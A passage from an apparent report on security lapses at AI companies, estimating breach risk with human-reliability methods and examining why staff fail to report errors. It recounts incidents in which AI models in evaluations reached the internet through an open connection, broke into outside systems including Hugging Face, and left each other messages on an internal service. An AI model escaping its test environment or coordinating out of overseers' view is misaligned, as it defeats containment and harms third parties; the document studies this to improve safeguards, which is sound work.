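- applying the same rule to experienced employees who change teams or take on an unfamiliar task;
- relying on automatic checks for open connections and public folders, which work the same way for everyone.

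Managers may overlook the third measure, and a senior researcher who is new to a task may be embarrassed to ask for help.

### What is known, and which data would settle the question

There is good evidence that people new to a job get injured more often, about three times as often in Ontario. There is weaker but still suggestive evidence that new employees fall for more phishing emails. There is almost no comparable evidence on people of low rank who have been in the same job for years, so an employer can infer little about the risk of error from low rank alone.

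It is reasonable to infer from other kinds of work that new employees at AI companies make more errors with weights and test environments than experienced staff, because they know less about which networks are closed and which folders are public. They could plausibly make two or three times as many errors on the same task, but the ratio could be close to one where software prevents most errors, or higher where safe work depends on unwritten local knowledge. Whether new employees cause most breaches also depends on how many there are, what they can access and who checks their work.

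AI companies could find out fairly easily, because their systems already log many of the relevant actions. For each lapse or near miss, a company would need to record:

- how long the person had worked there, and their rank;
- how often they had done that task before;
- what they could access at the time;
- whether anyone had reviewed the work;
- who had created any latent fault that contributed, and how experienced that person was at the time.

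It would also need the same information about work that went well, so that it could work out an error rate for each group.

One company might have too few serious lapses to compare junior and experienced staff reliably, but it could start by comparing how often each group makes common, harmless errors that automatic checks catch. Several companies could also pool their figures without naming anyone. They would have to define a lapse the same way and include errors that senior staff might prefer to call decisions, such as approving an exception that later left a test environment open.

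## Estimating the chance of a breach in a given year

A company without such records can still estimate its risk by splitting the path to a breach into steps and putting a number on each. The result will be rough, but working through the steps shows which assumptions matter most.

### From risky actions to a yearly chance

The first step is to count the actions that could cause a breach if somebody got them wrong, such as changing a firewall rule, sharing a folder or copying a checkpoint. The company then multiplies that count by the probability of an error in each action, and by the probability that each barrier misses the error:

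λ = N × p × b₁ × b₂

N is the number of risky actions in a year, p is the probability of an error in each, and b₁ and b₂ are the probabilities that the first and second barriers fail. The result, λ, is the expected number of breaches a year.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 200 junior employees each make 50 risky changes a year and get three in every 1,000 wrong. A colleague reviews each change and misses 10% of the errors. A technical barrier, such as an automatic check for open connections, misses 5% of those that remain.

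| Step | Calculation | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 200 × 50 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 10,000 × 0.003 | 30 |
| Errors that get past review | 30 × 0.10 | 3 |
| Errors that also get past the technical barrier | 3 × 0.05 | 0.15 |

A λ of 0.15 means one breach about every seven years on average. The chance of at least one breach in a given year is 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. Each of the year's 10,000 changes has a 0.000015 chance of causing a breach, so the chance that none does is 0.999985^10,000. That is almost exactly e^(−0.15), or 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of at least one breach.

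If inexperience triples the error rate, λ rises to 0.45 and the yearly chance of at least one breach rises to 36%. The chance rises less than threefold because some years would have more than one breach.

Biosafety offers a rough comparison. American laboratories report one or two releases a year for every 200 people approved to handle dangerous germs. That is between the three errors a year that get past review in the example and the 0.15 a year that get past every check.

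### The HEART method

The error rate of 0.003 comes from human reliability analysis, a branch of engineering that estimates how often people get tasks wrong. One of its simpler methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. J. C. Williams introduced it in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, according to *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009).

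The analyst starts by choosing one of nine general types of task, each with its own base error rate. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reproduce the full list, which includes these six:

| Type of task | Base error rate |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
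| Complex, requiring a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple, done rapidly or with little attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid, requiring little skill | 0.02 |
| Changing or restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar, done several times an hour by highly trained people with time to correct errors | 0.0004 |

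An engineer who changes a firewall rule by following a written procedure is doing the fifth type of task. If the same engineer rushes the change between two meetings, the third type may fit better, and its error rate is 30 times as high.

The analyst then looks for conditions that make errors more likely. HEART lists 38, each with a multiplier. The multiplier is 17 for an important situation that is new or rare, 11 for too little time to notice and correct errors, and 3 for inexperience, as in a newly qualified tradesman. These are maximum values, so the analyst judges how far each condition applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates its effect:

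effect = (multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

Suppose a new evaluator has to set up an isolated test environment before a deadline. One analyst might put inexperience at 0.5, unfamiliarity at 0.25 and time pressure at 0.2. These values give multipliers of 2, 5 and 3, which together raise the error rate thirtyfold, from 0.003 to 0.09. A second analyst could just as reasonably keep inexperience at 0.5 but put the other two conditions at 0.1 each, which gives an error rate of about 0.03, about a third of the first estimate.

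The threefold factor in the earlier example is HEART's maximum for inexperience and is close to the extra injury risk of new workers in Ontario. HEART's multiplier for unfamiliarity is much larger, and it applies equally to a senior engineer who has never set up such a test.

Bell and Holroyd warn that analysts can count the same factor twice. The example may do this, because its base rate of 0.003 is for a task "with some checking". If that checking includes a colleague's review, multiplying by 10% for review counts the review twice, and the true risk is higher than the estimate. A new employee's inexperience and unfamiliarity also overlap, so an analyst who applies both in full will probably overstate the risk.

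### How well these methods predict errors

In the main test of HEART, from 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to estimate the error rates of 30 tasks. The researchers knew the true rates, but the practitioners did not. Ten practitioners used HEART, and the others used two other methods, THERP and JHEDI. All three performed about equally well. *Estimating the impact of label design* (Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the estimates of 23 practitioners correlated significantly with the true rates, and that on average 72% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate.

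A later American study, described in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014), had nine teams of analysts predict how often nuclear plant operators would fail at certain actions in simulated emergencies. Up to four crews then attempted each action in a simulator, and the study compared the results with the predictions. All four crews failed the hardest action, three of four failed the next, and none failed the two easier ones.

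Most teams ranked the actions in roughly the right order, but many underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest ones. Teams using the same method often differed by up to a factor of ten. They also disagreed widely about the easiest action, which Liao and colleagues took as a sign that the field has no agreed base rate for good conditions. The study didn't test HEART, but the 0.003 in the example is a base rate of that kind. If it is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the yearly chance of a breach could be anything from 1.5% to 78%.

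HEART can also give absurd results when several conditions apply at once. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues asked eight experienced nurses to assess the task of giving an intravenous drug in a busy neonatal ward. With the old drug labels, the calculated error probability was 1.33. HEART's rules cap this at 1, which would mean nurses get every dose wrong. Better labels brought the figure down to 0.51, still far too high for any real ward. The finding that better labels reduce errors is more believable than either number.

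In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (2016), Bell and Williams checked the multipliers against newer research. They went through about 25,000 papers, found 180 with usable data, and kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged. They also added distraction as a condition, with a multiplier of up to 4. Williams invented the method and his firm helped pay for the review, so it isn't an independent test. Even so, Bell and Williams acknowledge doubt about how large the effects are, though not about whether they exist.

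HEART is therefore better for comparing two ways of doing a task than for predicting how many errors a company's staff will make. None of these studies tested it on engineers who set up cloud storage or isolated networks for AI models.

### When barriers share a cause of failure

Multiplying 10% by 5% is correct only if the technical barrier is as likely to catch an error that reviewers miss as it is to catch any other error. This is often untrue, for example when the reviewer and the automatic check rely on the same outdated list of closed networks.

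If the technical barrier always rests on the same false assumption as the review, it stops none of the errors that get past review. λ is then 3 instead of 0.15, and the yearly chance of a breach is 95% instead of 14%. Even a small overlap matters:

| Share of errors past review that the technical barrier can't catch | λ | Chance of a breach in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 14% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 25% |
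| 10% | 0.44 | 35% |
| 50% | 1.58 | 79% |
| All | 3 | 95% |

In each row, the technical barrier still misses 5% of the errors it is able to catch.

HEART cannot model such links. According to Bell and Holroyd, SPAR-H, a related method for nuclear plants, can. Its users rate how strongly one error makes the next more likely, from zero to complete, using factors such as whether the same crew does both tasks and how close the tasks are in time and place. SPAR-H also has separate base error rates for carrying out an action (0.001) and for working out what the situation is (0.01). Deciding whether a network is closed belongs in the second group, so such mistakes may be more common than the example assumes and harder for a reviewer to catch.

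In the Irregular case, the check on the simulated company's name could also go out of date. Irregular points out that people register new domains all the time, so a name that was free when engineers designed a test may belong to a real company by the time they run it. A second reviewer who relies on the original search will miss this, but a new search before each run will find it.

To find shared causes of failure, a company can list each barrier's assumptions and where the information behind them comes from. A barrier that measures the real state of the system is more independent than one that relies on a document about it. For example, a program on the test machine can try to reach an outside address. If it succeeds, the network is open, even if the document describes it as closed.

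A company that doesn't know whether its barriers are independent should work out the chance of a breach for each case and average the chances. If complete independence (14%) and complete overlap (95%) seem equally likely, the chance of a breach is about 55%. Averaging the two values of λ first would give 79%, which is too high.

### What the Irregular incidents imply

The published incidents provide a weak check on these numbers. Claude models broke into real systems or published harmful software in six of the 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic first searched, or about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly one in 64,000 to one in 11,000.

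But the incidents share a cause, the open connection. A million runs might have produced about 43 such incidents with the connection open, but would have produced none with it closed. The rate therefore isn't an estimate of the probability that an engineer leaves a connection open.

Company-years are a better unit. Models from four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google) entered real systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic began running cyber evaluations in February 2025, about 18 months before the incidents came to light. If the other three had been testing for about as long, the total is about six company-years.

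Irregular says all the disclosures refer to the same underlying issue. Counting that issue as one fault in six company-years gives a λ of 0.17 and a yearly chance of 15%. Counting each affected company separately gives a λ of 0.67 and a yearly chance of 49%. The first estimate is closer to how often somebody makes such an error, and the second is closer to how often a company is affected by one, since a contractor's mistake can affect all its customers.

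Both figures are unreliable. They leave out companies that had no incident, which makes them too high, and incidents that nobody has found or disclosed, which makes them too low. Even without these biases, one independent fault in six company-years is compatible with any yearly chance from 0.4% to 60%.

The count also leaves out OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers alongside Anthropic's incidents. The models in that attack broke out through a previously unknown software flaw, so it isn't evidence of how often staff leave a connection open.

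### What zero known leaks of weights imply

No closed lab is known to have released its weights by accident. Suppose this record covers 20 company-years, such as four companies over five years. The risk still isn't zero, just as a surgeon who has done 20 operations without a death could still lose the next patient.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the "rule of three" to surgeons in this position. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. For 20 company-years, that limit is 3/20, or 0.15 a year.

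The rule works because, at a rate of 0.15 a year, the chance of 20 years without an event is e^(−3), or 5%, and at higher rates the chance is lower. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 cases, since 3/n slightly overstates the probability when there are fewer. Treating 0.15 as λ avoids this overstatement, because 1 − e^(−0.15) is 13.9%, the same as the exact limit for 20 cases.

This limit applies only to leaks that would have become known. If outsiders would hear of only half of all leaks, the record is equivalent to ten company-years of full observation, and the limit rises to 0.3 leaks a year, or a 26% chance of at least one. If they would hear of one in ten, the record is equivalent to two company-years, and the limit rises to 1.5 a year, or a 78% chance.

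The limit is also not a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits out of caution can backfire when they go into further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of them makes the result more pessimistic still. If an analyst uses a 95% upper limit for the error rate and for each of two barriers, the chance that all three true values are at least that bad is about one in 8,000, provided the three are unrelated.

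The alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which combines the record with the analyst's prior belief. An analyst might have expected one accidental leak in 50 company-years and given that belief as much weight as 50 company-years of data. Adding 20 company-years without a leak changes the estimate to one in 70 company-years, or about 1.4% a year. Analysts without a firm belief often use a standard neutral starting point, but two common ones give 2.5% and 5% here. Analysts should therefore state their starting belief so that others can challenge it.

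### Which inputs matter most

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them doubles λ. The ones that matter most are those the company knows least about. In this table, one input of the example changes at a time:

| Input | Value in the example | Plausible range | Chance of a breach in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky changes per person | 50 | 20 to 100 | 6% to 26% |
| Error rate | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 | 4% to 30% |
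| Inexperience factor | 1 | 1 to 3 | 14% to 36% |
| Errors missed in review | 10% | 5% to 50% | 7% to 53% |
| Errors missed by the technical barrier | 5% | 1% to 100% | 3% to 95% |

The error-rate range is the one Aghaei and colleagues give for that type of task, and the top of the inexperience range is HEART's maximum. The other ranges are guesses.

The technical barrier matters most, mainly because it and the review may rest on the same false assumption. Staff experience matters much less. A company can test the barrier by planting harmless faults, such as an open route on a machine with no model on it, and counting how many the barrier catches. By the rule of three, it would have to catch 60 out of 60 to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%. The planted faults should include some on networks that the company's documents wrongly list as closed.

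The number of risky changes is the easiest input to estimate more accurately, because system logs already record most of them. The review's miss rate is harder to measure, because the company learns of a missed error only if something else later catches it.

### Ranges for isolation lapses and lost weights

The two kinds of breach need separate estimates, because far more people set up test environments than copy weights, and an open connection does not by itself give anyone a copy. These ranges are for one frontier company in one year and cover staff at all levels, including contractors:

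| Breach | Range for λ | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A model in a risky test has internet access that nobody intended | 0.16 to 2.3 | 15% to 90% |
| An outsider gets a full copy of closed weights through an honest error | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.1% to 5% |

The low end of the range for isolation matches the count of one shared fault in six company-years. The high end is close to the result of the example in which both barriers depend on the same assumption. That high end is plausible because Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations and found several more misconfigurations that models had used. A company that tests every connection before each run belongs near the bottom of the range, and one that relies on a contractor's assurance belongs near the top. The chance that a model then breaks into someone's systems is lower and depends on the model and its task.

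For weights, the high end of the range is the larger of the two neutral Bayesian estimates, and the low end comes from the formula. If a company follows RAND's advice and lets only 20 people copy weights, and each makes 50 copies a year, the example's error and barrier rates give a λ of 0.015 for an exposure. If an outsider takes a full copy in one exposure out of ten, which is a guess, λ for a loss is 0.0015, or roughly 0.1% a year. The range assumes that outsiders would hear of most losses. If they wouldn't, the true figure could be well above 5%.

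All these ranges are judgements, not confidence intervals. They rest on error rates from other industries, invented barrier rates, a single well-documented fault and a lack of news about leaks. We can still be fairly confident that isolation lapses are much more common than accidental losses of weights, because the two ranges don't overlap.

A company can estimate the risk from junior staff alone by multiplying λ by the share of breaches that junior staff cause. No public incident report gives that share. If it is between a third and two-thirds, the yearly chance is about 5% to 80% for isolation lapses and 0.03% to 3% for lost weights.

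## Why lapses go unreported or unheeded

Even after a lapse has got past every barrier, a company can often repair it before it does harm. Someone has to notice the lapse, tell a person who can do something about it, and get that person to act. Each step can fail. Nobody noticed the open connection at Irregular for about half a year. At the CDC in 2014, some staff knew about the contaminated flu sample about six weeks before the agency's leaders did. At OpenAI in 2026, staff saw signs that models were reaching the internet, but the tests continued.

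These failures all leave the lapse unfixed, so they look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. More alerts won't help an engineer who is afraid to admit an error, and encouraging people to speak up achieves little if their managers don't act on what they report.

The benefit of more reporting depends on how often managers act on reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose staff notice 50% of lapses and report 40% of those they notice, and managers act on 50% of the reports. The company then fixes 10% of lapses (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1). If staff start reporting everything they notice, it fixes 25%. But if managers act on only 10% of reports, the same improvement in reporting raises the share of lapses fixed from 2% to 5%.

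### How OpenAI's warnings went unheeded

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it show that staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier.

| Date | What happened | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Models reached the internet without permission and left each other messages on an internal software service | An internal team saw instances of both |
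| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Heavy use by the models crashed the service | Responders found signs of a break-in, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Models reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | None that OpenAI reports |
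| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | Another alert went off | Staff investigated, connected the two cases and stopped the tests |

Some of the people who could have connected these events didn't have the facts. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders on 27 June realized that the models were using the service as a message board. Just over a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and didn't understand what the messages meant. Their staff treated the crash as a break-in to one service, closed the route the models had used, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Models were on the internet again early the next day.

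Someone who knew what happened in both May and June would probably have realised that the models had been looking for ways out for weeks and sharing what they found, so closing one route was unlikely to stop them. OpenAI explains that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams.

The technical report doesn't give the ranks of the people involved or explain their reasoning, and *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticised it for containing essentially no employee reasoning. We therefore can't tell whether the person who gave the advice on 27 June was a junior engineer, or whether they had the authority to stop the test.

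The advice may even have been reasonable given what the on-call staff knew, since any hacking test is bound to set off alarms. If they didn't know about the internet access in May, they may have thought the model was doing roughly what the test required. Or they may have understood the danger but thought that stopping the test was someone else's decision. Training would help in the first case only if it covered what models had recently done, while the second case would require a clear rule about who may stop a test.

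OpenAI doesn't say whether the team that saw the internet access in May told anyone. The team may have reported it to people who did nothing, or may never have told anyone with the authority to stop the work. OpenAI admits weaknesses in both how it responded to early signs and how it escalated them, and has since promised clearer rules for both. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary accepts slightly more blame by saying "should have".

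Between 8 and 19 July, the main problem was that nobody noticed. OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may overstate how well they would do in the next case, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this one closely. An alert is also not enough by itself. The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, worked, but the people who investigated it let the test continue.

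### Pressure to release on time

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *The New York Times* saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprinted its story. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no further security measures followed.

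This is the clearest known case of employees at an AI company speaking up without effect. They had reported a problem in writing to people with the power to fix it. OpenAI's own account of the incident later supported them on one important point, listing the missing monitoring among the causes.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes a spokesman's reply that OpenAI has dedicated internal channels for raising safety concerns and takes every report seriously. OpenAI may well have such channels, but these employees already had a way to raise their concerns. Outside security researchers told the newspaper that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages, and that OpenAI also disregarded their reports initially.

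In 2024, OpenAI staff objected that the company had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes an insider who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its safety testing team said staff had completed all the tests, but on a compressed schedule that was "just not the best way to do it".

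David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Researchers interviewed for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) made a complaint similar to Robinson's about the leading AI companies in general.

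People who resign in protest or talk to reporters are likely to be more critical than their colleagues, so these accounts don't show how most staff feel. The emails are stronger evidence because the employees wrote them before anything had gone wrong, but no published source links the advice of 27 June to a release date. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, although a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved.

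Release pressure can still affect a decision like that one, because a halt delays work immediately and its benefit is usually invisible. If the on-call staff had stopped the test and nothing bad had happened, their colleagues would have seen only a lost day or two. Once the harm was public, OpenAI accepted far more disruption. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, and a month later its largest planned training run was still on hold.

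### Why people stay silent

Staff who notice a lapse often have good personal reasons to keep quiet. The main one, described in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), is that anyone who admits an error or asks for help may look incompetent, possibly in front of the people who decide on promotions, raises and projects. That person alone bears the harm, while the whole team benefits from the admission or question.

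Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, popularised the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that admitting an error or raising a doubt will not be held against the speaker. It doesn't mean niceness or low standards. A team of close friends may have little of it, because nobody wants to spoil the mood by disagreeing.

People also stay silent for reasons other than fear. Edmondson cites research showing that groups mostly discuss what all their members already know, and that people tend not to mention what only they know. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where one team knew about the internet access in May and another dealt with the crash in July.

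Many employees also follow unspoken rules about when it is acceptable to speak. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, identified five such beliefs through interviews and surveys:

- criticising a procedure offends whoever designed it;
- you need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem;
- you shouldn't go over your boss's head;
- you shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others;
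- speaking up will hurt your career.

Employees may have picked up these beliefs in earlier jobs or at school, so the beliefs can keep them quiet even under a manager who would welcome the news. The belief that they need solid data before speaking up is especially unhelpful when a model's isolation is in doubt. An evaluator who sees one odd line in a log has only a suspicion, and the quickest way to settle it is to tell somebody who can check the network.

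Busy people also fix problems without reporting them. Anita Tucker and Edmondson observed nurses at nine American hospitals known for excellent nursing. Each nurse ran into about one problem an hour, usually a missing supply or piece of information. In 93% of cases the nurse found a way round it and told nobody who could have prevented it from happening again. All of the nurses had worked on their unit for more than three years, so inexperience can't explain this. An engineer who finds a public folder and makes it private without telling anyone does the same thing, and the company doesn't learn that its default setting is wrong.

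Companies also fail to pass on what they know. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors on a large American construction site with a separate record of injuries. Contractors whose workers rated the safety climate as poor had left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in the log, compared with 47% for contractors with a good climate.

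The gap between the two groups fits the idea that climate affects reporting, but even the better contractors failed to record almost half of their injuries. The study measured what companies recorded for the regulator, not what workers told their supervisors, so workers may have reported some injuries that the contractor then kept out of the log.

### Why better-led hospital units recorded more errors

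In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a study of error reporting, Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better leadership and teamwork had more drug errors on record. She had expected them to make fewer.

The study covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They counted preventable errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so. The rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days, a tenfold difference. In addition, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

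Edmondson then ranked the units on each measure. Units whose nurse managers coached staff better tended to have higher error rates. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation between error rates and good relationships within the unit was also 0.74. Sicker patients didn't explain the result, because the link became slightly stronger after an adjustment for how ill they were.

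One explanation is that staff in well-led units are more willing to admit errors. A researcher who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, this ranking was very close to the ranking by error rate. In the least open unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

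The most useful evidence comes from separating the errors by how they were discovered. Among errors known only because someone reported them voluntarily, the correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79. Among errors that investigators also found in the charts, it was 0.31, which could easily be chance with so few units. If well-led units had made more errors, the correlation should have been about as strong for the errors found in the charts as for those reported voluntarily.

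The evidence is still thin. With eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. A direct survey measure of willingness to report correlated less strongly with the error rate, at 0.55, and the correlation wasn't statistically significant. Edmondson concedes that the study couldn't separate the errors people made from those that were detected, and can't show whether open units make fewer errors.

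However, the study shows that a count of reported errors is hard to interpret. Suppose one team at an AI company makes 20 configuration errors a year and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first team has 16 errors on record and the second has eight. A manager who compares only those numbers will praise the second team, even though it makes twice as many errors and leaves most of them unreported. If the manager also cuts the first team's bonus, both teams will report fewer errors next year, even if they make just as many.

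Later hospital research also found the opposite pattern. The review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* covers six studies of medication errors. Four of them linked better attitudes to safety with fewer errors, and one of those four used the hospitals' incident records. A unit where people talk openly about errors may report a larger share of them but also make fewer over time, so its count could rise or fall. Other evidence is needed to tell whether a low count is good news.

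### How strong the case for psychological safety is

Edmondson's 1999 study, which followed earlier research in hospitals, covered 51 work teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety showed more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. They also performed better, apparently because of this behaviour. A team's confidence in its own abilities made no difference to learning once psychological safety was taken into account.

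Many studies have since found similar links. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was associated with sharing information, learning, better performance and good relations between staff and their leaders.

Most of this large body of research compares survey answers at one point in time, so it can't establish what causes what, and more studies of the same kind won't fix that. Leaders who invite criticism may make people feel safe enough to report errors. But a team may also come to feel safe because its members reported errors and nothing bad happened. Or cheerful employees may simply give high marks to the boss, the team and their own honesty.

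*Psychological Safety as a Mediator* (Lee and Dahinten, 2021), which is typical of this research, surveyed 526 nurses at three South Korean hospitals. It found that those with more inclusive managers felt safer and were more inclined to speak up and report errors. The study measured intentions to report errors, not actual reports. People probably report fewer errors than they intend to, particularly when the error is their own and nobody else has seen it.

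The link between psychological safety and actual harm is weaker. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a 2025 review, found a significant relationship in five of nine studies, all with complications. In one, psychiatric units with less psychological safety restrained patients more often, while those with more of it secluded patients more often, and neither practice is clearly safer. The review also warns that many incident reports may reflect openness, while few may reflect either good work or fear.

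Experiments would be more convincing, but they are rare. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports one with more than 1,000 teams at a global healthcare company. Some managers were told to meet regularly with each of their staff to discuss that person's needs. This raised psychological safety, which suggests that managers can change how safe people feel. We can't infer from this how many more lapses an AI company would hear about, because people who feel safer may still not report them.

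More psychological safety may not always be better, either. Edmondson pointed out in 1999 that talking things over takes time and may not produce a useful result, so it could make a team less efficient at repetitive work that needs little improvement. In line with this, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) found in *The limits of psychological safety* that performance on routine tasks improved as psychological safety rose to a moderate level, but fell when it became very high. Holding the team jointly accountable for its work reduced this fall.

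AI companies have both routine work, such as copying a checkpoint by following a written procedure, and non-routine work, such as deciding what it means when a model leaves messages for other models. In the routine work, a team that feels free to improvise may skip a step. The finding also concerns how well people do the task, not whether they admit errors afterwards. A company can insist that engineers follow the procedure for copying weights and still thank an engineer who admits skipping a step.

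People probably report more when they don't expect to suffer for it. This fits the hospital and construction data, and people say the same in interviews. How much more they would report is unknown, and none of these studies covered an AI company.

### What is different for junior staff

Low rank makes people more hesitant to speak up. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors reported the most psychological safety, nurses less, and respiratory therapists, who had the lowest status, the least. The gap was smaller in units whose leaders invited and appreciated others' contributions.

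This evidence concerns rank, not time in the job, so it applies most directly to AI company staff who stay low in the hierarchy, such as technicians and contractors. The study also relied on a survey, as most of this research does.

New employees have further reasons to stay silent, though the evidence for these reasons is mostly indirect. They have more to fear from a single error because their colleagues know little else about them. An intern hoping for a permanent job may have only six weeks of good work to set against leaving a folder public, while a senior engineer has years. Contractors are in a similar position when their contracts are up for renewal. If they work for a separate firm, such as an outside tester, admitting a mistake could also lose that firm a customer.

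Fear of reporting an error may keep a person quiet whether or not it is justified. *Transformational Leadership and the Reporting of Patient Safety Events Among Emergency Nurses* describes the risk of reporting as "real or perceived". A company may never have punished anyone for an honest error, but a new employee can't know this unless somebody tells them or they see how a colleague is treated.

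Newcomers may also be unsure whether what they have seen is an error. Suppose a new evaluator notices that a test machine has downloaded a file. On some test machines this is normal, and on others it means the isolation has failed. An experienced colleague would know which kind this was. The newcomer may reasonably assume that whoever built the environment knew what they were doing, and the unspoken rule about solid data gives them another reason to wait. OpenAI's incident leaders, who presumably had plenty of experience, also failed to see what the signs meant in early July.

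Promising not to punish errors won't help an evaluator who stays silent because they don't think there is an error to report. It would help to give evaluators permission to report things that turn out to be harmless, and to answer those reports quickly and in a friendly way. An evaluator whose first such report gets a sarcastic reply may not make another.

Finally, a new employee may not know whom to tell. An open connection in a hacking test might need to go to the evaluation team, the network engineers, the security team or the outside firm that built the test. At OpenAI, it was unclear which of several teams was responsible for the models' behaviour, and the company had to promise to specify which ones must respond. An intern could hardly have worked that out alone. Many newcomers will tell their supervisor, which works unless the supervisor caused the lapse, is away, or is trying to meet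 a deadline.

Senior staff also have reasons not to report lapses. Reporting one may force an architect to admit that a design they defended for years was unsafe, or may delay a release that a manager promised to executives. The experienced nurses whom Tucker and Edmondson observed hardly ever passed problems on. No study has measured what share of their lapses junior and senior staff at AI companies report.

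That gap also distorts any comparison between junior and senior staff. If junior staff make twice as many errors but report half as large a share of them, both groups will have the same number of errors on record. A company that relied on voluntary reports would then conclude that experience makes no difference.

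## How to set up a reporting system and check that it works

A reporting system should let whoever notices a security lapse tell someone who can stop the work before a model or an outsider finds the gap. The company also needs a second source of information about lapses to check the reports against, because the number of reports doesn't show how many lapses staff didn't report. American aviation has run such a system for 50 years, and an AI company can copy much of it.

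### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company but had no way to warn other airlines, as NASA (2021) recounted when it presented its aviation incident reporting system to people in cybersecurity.

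The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that pilots would not confide in the body that could punish them. So since April 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, has run the system, and the FAA has paid for it.

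A report goes through these steps, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation sends a report online or by post.
2. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read it within five working days.
3. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter.
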